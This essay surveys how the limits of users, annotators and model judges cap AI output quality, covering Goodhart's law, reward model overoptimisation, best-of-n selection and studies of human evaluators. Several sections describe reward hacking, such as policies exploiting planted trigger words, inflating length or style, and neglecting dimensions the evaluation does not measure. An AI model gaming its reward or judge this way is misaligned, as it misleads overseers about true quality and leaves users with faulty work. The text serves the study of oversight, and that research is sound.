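# How the Limits of Users and Evaluators Cap the Quality of AI Output

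## The claim and the ideas behind it

People who use AI systems tend to keep the output that looks good to them, and developers train the systems on the same kind of approval. Suppose a shop owner who cannot read code asks an AI system for a program that tracks stock. The owner enters one sale, sees the count fall by one, and keeps the program. The program may lose a sale whenever two tills record sales at the same moment, or it may never save a usable backup, and the owner's test would not reveal either fault.

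The shop owner is the *judge*, the person or system that decides whether an output is good. In other cases the judge may be a paid annotator or another AI model. The judge's verdict is called *approval*. *True quality* is how good the output is by the standard the user would apply with full knowledge and enough time. Users rarely have either, so approval is used as a proxy for true quality. A judge's *false-positive rate* is the share of bad outputs that the judge accepts.

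Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, introduced the term "vibe coding" in February 2025 for accepting AI-written code with little inspection, according to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026). Non-programmers now build applications this way through conversational services such as Replit. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of what practitioners had written outside academic journals, describes such people quickly getting stuck on bugs they can neither diagnose nor fix.

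*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a real case close to the shop owner's, in which a woman without software training used AI agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice, with scheduling, payroll and note-taking. She could try a page to see whether it worked, but she could not see whether a backup was usable or an audit had finished. She was far more careful than the shop owner. Separate agents reviewed each change, and she had failures recreated on purpose to find out whether the tests would catch them. Even so, several backup monitors confirmed only that intermediate steps had happened, one audit stopped running without raising an alarm, and one report left missing checks out of the total when it calculated its pass rate. The clearest failures were in the parts of the system she could not inspect directly, though one operator and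 one platform are little evidence of how common such failures are.

### The Peter Principle

According to a saying with no known author, AI rises to the level of its users' incompetence. The saying adapts the Peter Principle, which Laurence J. Peter and Raymond Hull set out in a satirical 1969 book. Under this principle, a firm keeps promoting an employee who does each job well, until the employee reaches a job they do badly and stays there. Given enough time and enough levels of jobs, the firm fills up with people doing jobs they are bad at.

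The Peter Principle began as a joke and was later tested in *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019). The paper studied sales workers at 131 firms and found evidence that firms put current performance ahead of other qualities when they chose managers, which is consistent with the principle. *The Peter Principle Isn't Just Real, It's Costly* (NBER, 2018) reports figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered 214 firms. Doubling a salesperson's sales raised the chance of promotion by 14.3 percent relative to the base rate. Among those who became managers, a doubling of earlier sales was associated with a 7.5 percent decline in the sales of each subordinate. This could happen even if selling well doesn't make people manage badly, because weak sellers may need some other merit to win promotion, and those who are promoted should then be better managers.

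The Peter principle also has a purely statistical reading, which matters more for AI. Lazear (2003), in *The Peter Principle*, imagines a firm that promotes everyone who tosses three heads in a row. One employee in eight passes. When the firm asks those employees to do it again, seven out of eight fail, although nothing about them has changed. In Lazear's model the firm observes A + ε, where A is lasting ability and ε is luck or measurement error. Among employees who meet the standard for promotion, the average ε is above zero, because good luck helped some of them meet it. In the next period the average ε is zero again, so average performance drops.

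A firm that understands this raises its bar for promotion. In one of Lazear's worked examples, a firm that could observe ability perfectly would promote anyone whose ability is above 2. When luck varies as much as ability, the best bar is 4.01; when luck varies only a tenth as much, it is 2.08. A judge who knows the verdict is noisy should therefore demand more before accepting. The shop owner had good reason to distrust a single trial but demanded very little. A higher bar would not have helped much with the backups, because a stricter check of the stock count doesn't test them.

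The saying about AI moves the incompetence from the employee to the boss. In Peter and Hull's firm, promotions stop because somebody notices bad work, while in the AI version the process can settle at a bad result because nobody notices. The closest saying in print keeps the older meaning and concerns the limits of the AI rather than those of the people who check it. Erkeletyan writes in *3 Questions you've never dared to ask* that "Any AI tends to rise to its level of incompetence", by which he means that people keep raising their demands until the AI fails to meet them.

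### Three claims in one saying

The saying combines three claims that need separate evidence.

The *stopping claim* is that users stop asking for better work once they can no longer see faults. This can happen without any training or change to the model. For example, a shop owner would send a program back if its stock count were wrong, but stops asking for improvements when the count is right.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this in a laboratory. Thirty-six people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the researchers planted a defect that the supplied checks did not catch, and they had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or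 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 16.7 percent of these silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced programmers 57.1 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. When a defect made the checks fail visibly, participants readily spotted that something was wrong. So these users were willing to reject bad work, but they lacked a sign that the work with silent defects was bad.

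Professionals report the same experience. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh. Of these, 99.1 percent said they had accepted AI-written code that later proved to contain a subtle bug, and 93.1 percent agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not explain afterwards. Both figures count developers who had the experience at least once, whether with one piece of code in a thousand or with half of them, so they don't give a false-positive rate.

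The *training claim* is that training a model on a judge's approval improves it only as far as the judge can tell better outputs from worse ones. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), one form of this training, people rate or compare a model's outputs. Developers usually fit a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those ratings. They then train the original model, called the *policy*, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) works the same way, except that a model replaces the human raters.

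When two answers differ only in a way the judge cannot detect, the judge can rate the better one higher only by luck, so the training signal does not push the policy towards it. *The cap* is the limit that a judge's ability sets on how far its feedback can improve output. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states the general form for AI evaluation. A judge can certify that two things differ but never that they are the same, and the judge's resolution, meaning how fine a difference it can detect, limits what an evaluation can certify. Pressing the examined model harder does not raise that limit, though drawing more out of the judge can.

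Researchers at OpenAI hold much the same view of their own methods. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) call the human capacity to evaluate output correctly a fundamental limit on RLHF. They trained models to criticize other models' answers, and these critics identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that had been rated "flawless". Each of those ratings was a false positive in data meant to show the model what good work looks like.

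The training claim applies more widely than the stopping claim, because annotators' blind spots affect everyone who later uses the model, including experts. But it covers only what annotators' feedback can do. A developer can add other signals, such as running code against tests, and a user may then receive better work than they could have recognised or asked for. The saying as a whole therefore goes too far, because output can rise above the level at which users stop asking.

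The *delegation claim* is that users hand over larger tasks after each success, until they see failures or can no longer detect them. *The LLM Peter Principle*, an essay by a programmer, describes this pattern in coding tools, though critics object that a model, unlike an employee, doesn't need promotion as a reward. Users who see failures learn where to stop and can take back some of the work. But if a task exceeds the user's ability to check it, the user mistakes unnoticed failures for successes and hands over even more.

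*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) suggests a reason why checking would fall behind even without any trickery by the AI. More capable agents produce longer and more intricate output, so a verdict of fixed size, such as a score or a yes, carries less and less information about it. The paper argues for this assumption but does not measure it. The assumption could fail for tasks where the result is easy to check, however long the work behind it was.

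### Goodhart's law

All three claims involve somebody choosing by a proxy, a problem with an older literature. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it to control events. The popular version of *Goodhart's law* is that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect more exactly, as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy because of optimisation, and distinguishes four ways this can happen.

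- *Regressional*: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it.
- *Extremal*: selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- *Causal*: the person using the proxy intervenes in a way that breaks its link to the goal.
- *Adversarial*: another agent, with goals of its own, breaks the link.

The regressional variant is the most relevant to the stopping claim. Manheim and Garrabrant write the proxy as M = G + noise, where G is the goal, the same form as Lazear's A + ε. A user who asks for several versions and keeps the most impressive one is selecting partly for true quality and partly for luck in looking good. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the mildest of the four, and *Embedded Agency* (2019), a study of the theory of reasoning agents, says it seems the easiest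 to overcome, since a judge who knows how noisy the proxy is can discount for it.

Delegation introduces the extremal variant. One successful trial may be decent evidence that a ten-line script works and almost no evidence that a payroll system does, but the user learned to trust such trials by working on scripts. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the two variants to that between interpolation and extrapolation. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up, with little warning from earlier successes.

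All four variants are relevant to the training claim, because training optimizes the proxy much harder than a user picking among drafts does. Noise in the ratings causes the regressional variant, and a policy that drifts towards outputs unlike any the raters saw causes the extremal one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates the causal variant with answer length. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper set aside the adversarial variant, saying that the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate their reward deliberately, and warned that its results might not hold for models that could.

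*Reward hacking* occurs when a policy earns more reward by exploiting the reward's errors, without doing the intended task better. The policy need not intend to cheat. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains why developers can miss reward hacking in RLHF: the reward rises and the policy's measured distance from its starting point stays within the permitted range, so the usual training charts look healthy. Only a separate evaluation, outside the training loop, would show that true quality had fallen. Model judges are vulnerable to the same problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) restates Goodhart's law for them: under enough pressure, a system tends to satisfy the reward signal instead of the real objective if it can learn the signal and satisfy it more easily.

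Optimising harder for a measure of quality can stop improving quality or start to reduce it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the first case the *weak* Goodhart's law and the second the *strong* one. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal, that is, on how often very large errors occur. Long tails favour the harmful case, so optimising for the approval of a judge who is nearly always right but occasionally very wrong can do more harm than optimising for that of a judge who is slightly wrong about everything.

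Researchers who want to raise the cap work on *scalable oversight*, methods that help a weaker judge reliably supervise a more capable system. For example, McAleese and colleagues trained critic models that list suspected faults in code. A human reviewer reads the list alongside the code and has to decide which faults are real, because the critics sometimes report bugs that do not exist.

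## How selection by an imperfect judge limits quality

The simplest kind of judge only accepts or rejects, as the shop owner did with the stock program. Let p be the share of a model's outputs that are correct. The judge accepts a share T of the correct outputs (the *true-positive rate*) and a share F of the incorrect ones (the false-positive rate). The correct share of accepted work is then

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

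Suppose that half of a model's outputs are correct, and that the judge accepts 90 percent of the correct outputs and 30 percent of the incorrect ones. Out of every 100 outputs, the judge accepts 45 correct ones and 15 incorrect ones. Approval is 60 percent, and 75 percent of the accepted work is correct. If the judge accepts 60 percent of the incorrect outputs instead, it accepts 45 correct ones and 30 incorrect ones. Approval rises to 75 percent, while the correct share of accepted work falls to 60 percent. The model is the same in both cases, but a developer who tracked only approval would record a gain of 15 points.

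More attempts help only up to a point. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance that a user ends up with a correct output after N attempts, if the user keeps one of the accepted outputs at random:

(pT / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where s = pT + (1 − p)F.

Here s is the chance that the judge accepts any one attempt. The first factor is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, which does not depend on N. The second is the chance that the judge accepts at least one attempt, which approaches 1 as N grows. With p at 50 percent, T at 90 percent and F at 30 percent, the success rate is 45 percent with one attempt, 63 percent with two and 74 percent with five, and it never exceeds 75 percent. Five attempts include at least one correct output 97 percent of the time, so most of the remaining failures come from the judge's errors.

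The gap can be much wider in practice. Iyengar reports results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on MATH, a set of competition problems. With enough attempts, the model produced at least one correct answer for 98 percent of the problems. When a majority vote served as the judge, selecting the model's most common answer, the selected answer was right only about 43 percent of the time.

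The same judge is less useful on hard tasks. If only 10 percent of outputs are correct, and the judge accepts 90 percent of correct outputs and 30 percent of incorrect ones, only 25 percent of the accepted outputs are correct. So an accepted answer that comes after many failures deserves extra suspicion, as *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) argues. For a judge who accepts every correct answer and 5 percent of incorrect ones, the paper's formula implies that about 21 percent of passing answers are wrong if one attempt in five passes, 47 percent if one in ten passes, and all of them if one in twenty passes. When human experts rechecked accepted answers to maths problems, the share of false positives rose with the number of attempts.

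*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) assigns a penalty to each false positive, such as a program that passes its tests but has a subtle bug. A model solves easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where false positives are more common. Past some number of attempts, the expected penalty outweighs the benefit. If the penalty for a false positive is large enough, the best number of attempts is zero.

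The formula treats F as a property of the judge, but F also depends on which model made the mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers. In one of these, the false-positive rate of a checker without an answer key rose from 32 to 83 percent as the model it checked got stronger. If T stays at 90 percent and the stronger model gets 70 percent of its outputs right instead of 50, the correct share of accepted work still falls from 74 to 72 percent.

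Taking the majority of several verdicts removes errors that vary from one verdict to the next, but it reinforces errors that recur. Suppose a judge accepts each correct output 90 percent of the time, 40 percent of incorrect outputs are plausible enough to pass 70 percent of the time, and the rest never pass. If half of all outputs are correct, 76 percent of those accepted by a single verdict are correct. A majority over very many verdicts accepts every correct output but also every plausible wrong one, so the correct share drops to 71 percent. Iyengar proves that, in general, extra verdicts lower the correct share that many attempts can reach if they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Model judges met this condition on one set of maths problems, where a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges, but not on a set of science questions.

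### Picking the best of several

A user who asks for several drafts and keeps the most impressive one is ranking outputs. Suppose the true quality of a model's outputs is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the judge's score is true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The scores then have variance 1 + s², of which quality contributes only 1. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* includes a proof that, in this situation, a fraction 1/(1 + s²) of a high score reflects true quality on average, and the rest comes from the judge's error.

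Let mₙ be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The highest of n scores averages mₙ√(1 + s²). Multiplying this by 1/(1 + s²) gives the expected true quality of the chosen output:

mₙ / √(1 + s²).

| Candidates | Judge's error (s) | Average winning score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
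| 100 | 3 | 7.93 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 12.18 | 1.22 |

A poor judge (s = 3) choosing from 100 candidates does no better than a fairly good judge (s = 1) choosing from five. The poor judge would still give the winner a much higher score, averaging 7.93 instead of 1.64. Extra candidates also add less and less quality, because mₙ grows only about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of n. For the poor judge, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 adds 0.43 to true quality, while reducing the error from 3 to 1 with the same 100 candidates would add 0.98.

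In this model, quality never stops rising, however bad the judge is, because a higher score is always at least weak evidence of higher quality. When the judge only accepts or rejects outputs, quality has a ceiling because acceptance does not distinguish one accepted output from another.

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured how quickly selection loses its value as a checker gets worse. A model with one billion parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 512 school maths questions, and a checker chose one answer per question. A randomly chosen answer was right 21 percent of the time, and a perfect checker raised this to 77 percent. When Hou flipped 10 percent of the checker's verdicts at random, accuracy fell to 53 percent. It fell to 29 percent with 30 percent flipped, and back to 21 percent with half flipped. A checker that judged answers only by their format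 also got 21 percent.

### Differences the judge cannot see

Random errors do much less harm in training than in picking answers. Hou also used these checkers to train the model, which began at 18 percent correct on a separate set of test questions. Training with the perfect checker raised this to 44 percent. With 10 percent of verdicts flipped, two runs reached 42 and 46 percent, so the errors did no measurable harm. Two runs with the format checker reached only 26 and 23 percent, although 97 percent of the answers had the right format.

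Training averages over thousands of verdicts. If a checker flips each verdict with probability ε, correct answers earn an average reward of 1 − ε and incorrect ones earn ε, so correct answers still earn more as long as ε is below one half. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) generalises this to unequal error rates. In its model of repeated training, the direction of accuracy depends only on whether the checker accepts correct answers at a higher rate (T) than incorrect ones (F). Accuracy climbs if T is larger, drifts if the two are equal and collapses if F is larger.

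Suppose, as a simplified case, that a developer retrains a model after each round to produce correct and incorrect outputs in the same proportions as the work the judge accepted. By the acceptance formula, each round multiplies the odds of a correct output by T/F. If the judge accepts 90 percent of correct outputs (T) and 30 percent of incorrect ones (F), a model that starts out half right reaches 75 percent correct after one round, 90 after two and 96 after three. If F is 60 percent, the model still improves, but more slowly, reaching 60, 69 and then 77 percent.

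Experiments only partly support the theory that random errors slow learning without lowering the final result. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models to write code while adding false passes and false failures to the test results. The best score in a run was 0.892 with 5 percent of each error, 0.869 with 30 percent and 0.851 with 40 percent. Most of these figures come from single runs, and a best score does not show whether performance later declined. Gupta and Joshi report that one model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when 30 percent of its rewards were flipped. Random errors can also lower the final result if the developer has a fixed training budget or penalises the model for moving far from its starting point.

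Rad and colleagues' result, which seems to leave no room for a cap, assumes that every wrong output has the same chance of passing. A judge with a blind spot passes some wrong outputs every time. *What Lies Beyond Perception* proves that two outputs that look identical to the judge must receive the same verdict, because the verdict depends only on what the judge perceives. The same holds for scores, rankings and written critiques, and repeating the judgement or training for longer does not change this. However many single sales the shop owner enters, a program that loses simultaneous sales will do as well as one that handles them. Entering sales at two tills at once would immediately show the difference.

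An AI system can also put less effort into whatever the judge doesn't see. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* adapts an economic model of employees who neglect the duties that nobody measures. In its version, quality has N dimensions, the evaluation covers only K of them, and the AI system has limited effort to divide among all N. A number λ between 0 and 1 represents how much the evaluation, rather than the user's real goals, drives the system's behaviour. The system gives unmeasured dimensions only 1 − λ of their proper weight, and the reward adds weight to the measured ones.

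For example, suppose two dimensions matter equally and quality in each grows with the square root of effort. The best split of effort is then half and half. But suppose the evaluation measures only one dimension and rewards it at its true weight. If λ is 0.5, the system puts 80 percent of its effort into the measured dimension, and total quality is 5 percent below the best possible. If λ is 0.9, it puts in 99 percent, and total quality is 23 percent below. The model requires only that the system behave as if it were dividing up a budget of effort, which need not resemble human effort.

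The damage is smaller when hidden and visible qualities improve together. Work that makes a program's reasoning more accurate may also make it more coherent, so a judge who checks only accuracy would improve both. The model does not apply if the evaluation covers every dimension, which the paper considers possible in formal verification, where a computer proves that a program meets its specification. The paper also treats a single overall score as covering only one dimension, which seems too pessimistic. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that one number can rank outputs perfectly for a particular task. How much a score covers depends on which differences between outputs affect it.

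Coverage may also shrink as AI systems become more capable, but *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* only assumes this. It proves a related claim about tools by further assuming that some constant fraction of tool pairs interact in ways that need their own checks, and that evaluation budgets grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools. If every pair interacts, 10 tools bring at least 55 things to check and 20 tools bring at least 210. The problem would be much milder for a developer whose tools rarely interact, or who can test many interactions at once.

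### When quality levels off or falls

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true quality may change as selection by a flawed score gets stronger: it may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The size of the judge's errors does not determine which of these happens. For example, a judge who scores everything 0.2 too high would still pick the same outputs as a perfect one. Wahi gives an example of quality that rises and then falls, using a model that can produce only five outputs.

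| Output | Share of attempts | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

This judge's scores are nearly right for 96 percent of the model's outputs. Outputs taken at random have an average quality of 0.31. Keeping the highest-scoring of eight raises the average to 0.68, mostly because output c is usually among them and scores highest. Keeping the highest-scoring of 100 lowers it to 0.29, because the rare outputs d and e now appear and score higher than c. With still more candidates, quality approaches 0.10. A second judge in Wahi's example scores d and e accurately but gives the common, worthless output 0.90, its highest score, so quality falls as soon as there is more than one candidate.

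Training can produce the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured the curve in 2022. Human ratings were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The large reward model's scores rose and then fell, while the small models' scores kept climbing. This decline in true quality is called *overoptimisation*.

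For picking the best of n, the curve fitted the formula

R = d(α − βd).

In the formula R = d(α − βd), R is the gain in true quality and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the chosen outputs have moved from what the model would normally produce. The coefficient α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β is the rate at which the judge's errors reduce that gain as d grows. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then held for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the fit was R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

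*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that larger reward models had a smaller β, so a policy could optimise against them for longer before quality fell. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at nearly the same distance. This fits the idea that the judge limits improvement, though the comparison covered only two policy sizes. The experiment also treated the large reward model used to measure quality as correct by definition, so it left out the errors that annotators make in real training and that reward models learn from them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that other researchers have since found the same curve in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

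Independent normal errors only slow improvement, so they can't explain the decline. One possible cause is *heavy-tailed* error, where enormous mistakes are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines the expected quality of outputs that score above a threshold as that threshold rises. If the errors are independent of quality and light-tailed enough, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit. If the errors have heavier tails than quality does, expected quality returns to the average of the unselected outputs, because an extreme score then most likely comes from a huge error on an otherwise ordinary output.

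Heavy tails probably do not explain the 2022 curves, because the scores looked mostly light-tailed when Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. They suspect that the errors depended on quality instead. In their example, a judge is exactly right about outstanding and terrible outputs but unreliable about ordinary ones, and is right on average at every level of quality. The very highest scores go to ordinary outputs that the judge happened to overrate, so extreme selection brings quality back to average.

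When a judge's errors depend on the true quality of the outputs, the output the judge selects can be worse than average. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses a case in which the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be larger for worse outputs, so the highest scores go to the outputs with the lowest true quality. A user who finds confident nonsense more impressive than a careful answer would be roughly this kind of judge.

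Gupta and Joshi conclude that, in training, whether the policy can find and repeat the judge's errors matters more than how often the judge errs. They describe arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, who altered a checker so that it wrongly rewarded certain words. When the word was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under the unaltered checker. When it was the opening "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because using it brought too little reward. Policies trained against model judges have also found similar triggers that nobody planted.

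Many real checkers have errors that are harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families using test suites that let some faulty programs through. The share of faulty programs that passed did not grow, which is what Rad and colleagues' theory predicts when T is above F. However, close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated in certain tasks, which the average does not show.

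Quality can also stay flat while the reward rises. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model that was rewarded for surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7, while a separate measure of true performance stayed near zero. The model had changed its style as far as the limit on answer length allowed, and these changes had almost nothing to do with whether its answers were correct.

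### What the model already knows

A user who cannot tell good work from bad still benefits from a better model, because the cap on feedback does not limit what a model already knows. The best-of-n figures in the table are relative to the average output of the model in use, so a better model raises the quality that every figure represents. If one model's average output is one standard deviation better than another's, a single unjudged draft from it has an expected quality of 1 on the weaker model's scale. The weaker model reaches only 0.79 when a poor judge picks from 100 of its drafts. A strong model can even outperform the weaker supervisor whose labels it was trained on.

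In Hou's experiment, the untrained model answered 0.08 percent of the questions correctly with one prompt. Adding three worked examples to that prompt raised the score to 18 percent, without any feedback from a judge.

It is easy to credit a judge with improvements that came from the model. Gupta and Joshi discuss experiments in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model, with completely random rewards. Its accuracy on a standard test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Other model families improved little or got worse under random rewards. Researchers disagree about why Qwen improved. The training method may have amplified a useful habit the model already had, such as reasoning in code. The model may also have seen the test before, since it could reconstruct more than half of the problems after reading the first 60 percent of each.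 In either case, the random rewards gave it no information about which answers were right.

A model's existing abilities also limit how much a good judge can help. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, feedback changes how often the model gives each kind of answer it already produces. If the model never answers a problem correctly, even a perfect judge has nothing to accept, and training on that problem does not start.

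## What users can and cannot tell about an answer

How often a person accepts bad work depends heavily on what is wrong with it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 paid online workers to check figures from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. On each screen, workers saw a table and a value that an AI had supposedly found in it, and judged whether the value was correct. The researchers had written the AI's supposed suggestions themselves, which let them choose the errors.

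The workers caught 82 percent of typos in numbers, such as a wrong digit, and 77 percent of values taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of values that broke the rules for what counted as a valid figure, which is worse than chance, although the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. Workers also rejected correct suggestions. Only 21 percent accepted a correct value that they needed to know the two ways companies account for the electricity they buy to recognize. The experiment used only ten tables, so the rates for each kind of error might be quite different with other tables.

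Some faults are harder for a reader to find than others. A reader can catch a wrong digit by comparing two numbers on the same screen, but can't notice an omission from the answer alone. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a summary that sets a story in a medieval kingdom but leaves out that its king is a character in the video game Minecraft, which the story reveals in its last lines.

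A false premise can be just as hard to see. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots about a summit on AI and democracy in Brussels that never took place. The answer from Google's Gemini described the event, listed its outcomes and cited credible sources. The sources covered the same topics, so a reader who glanced at them would have found them relevant. The reader would have had to look for the summit itself to find the mistake.

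### Cues that stand in for quality

In a study by Oliveira and colleagues, three evaluators graded answers from four chatbots over three rounds without knowing which chatbot wrote each answer. They found answers with more references more credible and denser answers more satisfying, even when the references were outdated, irrelevant or impossible to open. On a question about bus passengers' rights after a delay, one chatbot wrote 386 words and Gemini wrote 1,551, but the longer answer was not correspondingly better.

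Evaluators often favoured answers with extra material, even when it was useless. One prompt asked for a trip to Japan to see the cherry blossom, with travel possible only in mid-May. The chatbot recommended three blossom festivals outside those dates, and mentioned only at the end that the trees have usually finished flowering by mid-May. The evaluators rarely reported such problems.

Length and references are reasonable signs of care in human writing because they take effort. A model can produce them with almost no effort, so they are much weaker evidence of care in its answers. The same is true of confident wording. Oliveira and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues in which phrases such as "I am sure" raised people's trust in an answer. Longer explanations also raised trust, even when they were less accurate.

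Even when the evaluators had separate questions about correctness, depth, relevance and other qualities, they often mixed these up and seemed to fall back on one general impression. They also disagreed with each other. When a chatbot planned a journey to a meeting, one evaluator gave it the lowest mark for relevance, another the middle mark and the third the highest.

Once an answer seemed useful and on topic, the evaluators became less likely to check its facts, dates or causal claims. Consistent with this, workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment spent no longer on screens with a wrong suggestion (54 seconds on average) than on screens with a right one (55 seconds).

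The evidence on cues from Oliveira and colleagues is suggestive at best. All three evaluators belonged to the research team. The study also did not vary the length of answers while holding their accuracy fixed, so it cannot show how much an extra page or ten more references would increase a user's approval.

### Lack of skill and lack of effort

People may miss a fault because they can't recognise it, don't have time to look, or don't think looking is worth the trouble. An early experiment by Saunders and colleagues removed the time limit. Some annotators wrote summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect, and a second group listed every fault they could find. The researchers asked the second group to take enough time to find all possible criticisms at least 90 percent of the time. The group found the planted flaw in only 27 percent of cases.

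More time alone would probably not have helped these annotators much. Others who also saw criticisms written by a model found the flaw 45 percent of the time and took only slightly longer, which suggests that the first group did not know where to look. Lack of effort may still have played a part, because the instructions told annotators to read only as much of the original text as they needed.

Beck and colleagues varied effort and incentive directly. Half of the workers had to supply the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to supply values rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct, and their overall accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the others. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for workers' age, attitudes and other traits.

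The extra work seems to have made people more lenient without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Leniency raises both the true-positive and false-positive rates, while skill widens the gap between them.

The researchers offered half of the workers a 75-pence bonus for being among the most accurate tenth, but this made no meaningful difference to accuracy. The workers may already have been trying and found the task too hard, or the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach. The total time workers spent had almost no correlation with accuracy, but slower workers did somewhat better once the analysis accounted for their other traits. That link may not be causal, because the researchers did not assign workers to go slowly or quickly.

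Workers who had expressed more scepticism about AI in an earlier survey caught more errors and were more accurate. However, four of the seven suggestions that counted towards accuracy were wrong, so the test favoured suspicious people. Suppose a sceptic catches 70 percent of errors and wrongly rejects 30 percent of correct suggestions, while a trusting worker catches 50 percent and wrongly rejects 10 percent. When four in seven suggestions are wrong, the sceptic is right 70 percent of the time and the trusting worker 67 percent. When one in twenty is wrong, the sceptic is still right 70 percent of the time, but the trusting worker is right 88 percent.

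Each cause needs a different remedy. If reviewers avoid rejecting work because of the effort involved, a firm can reduce that effort, for example by having one group flag errors and another correct them, as Beck and colleagues suggest. Higher pay can help reviewers who could do better if they tried. A reviewer who doesn't understand an accounting rule needs training, a more knowledgeable colleague or a test that makes the fault visible, as failing checks did for the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study.

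### Error or taste

Some disagreements between experts and other people may not involve a mistake. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared how 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing and 516 general readers with college degrees judged literary prose.

The MFA writers and three AI models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of a famous author. Readers saw a human passage beside an AI passage, without labels, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw a passage by the original author and chose the closer imitation. The MFA writers also judged passages, but never their own.

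In the first condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and sample passages as the human writers. This gave 150 pairs for 50 authors. Three MFA readers and 19 general readers judged each pair on both questions, making 6,600 judgements. In the second condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. This gave 90 pairs. Three MFA readers and 21 general readers judged each pair, making 4,320 judgements.

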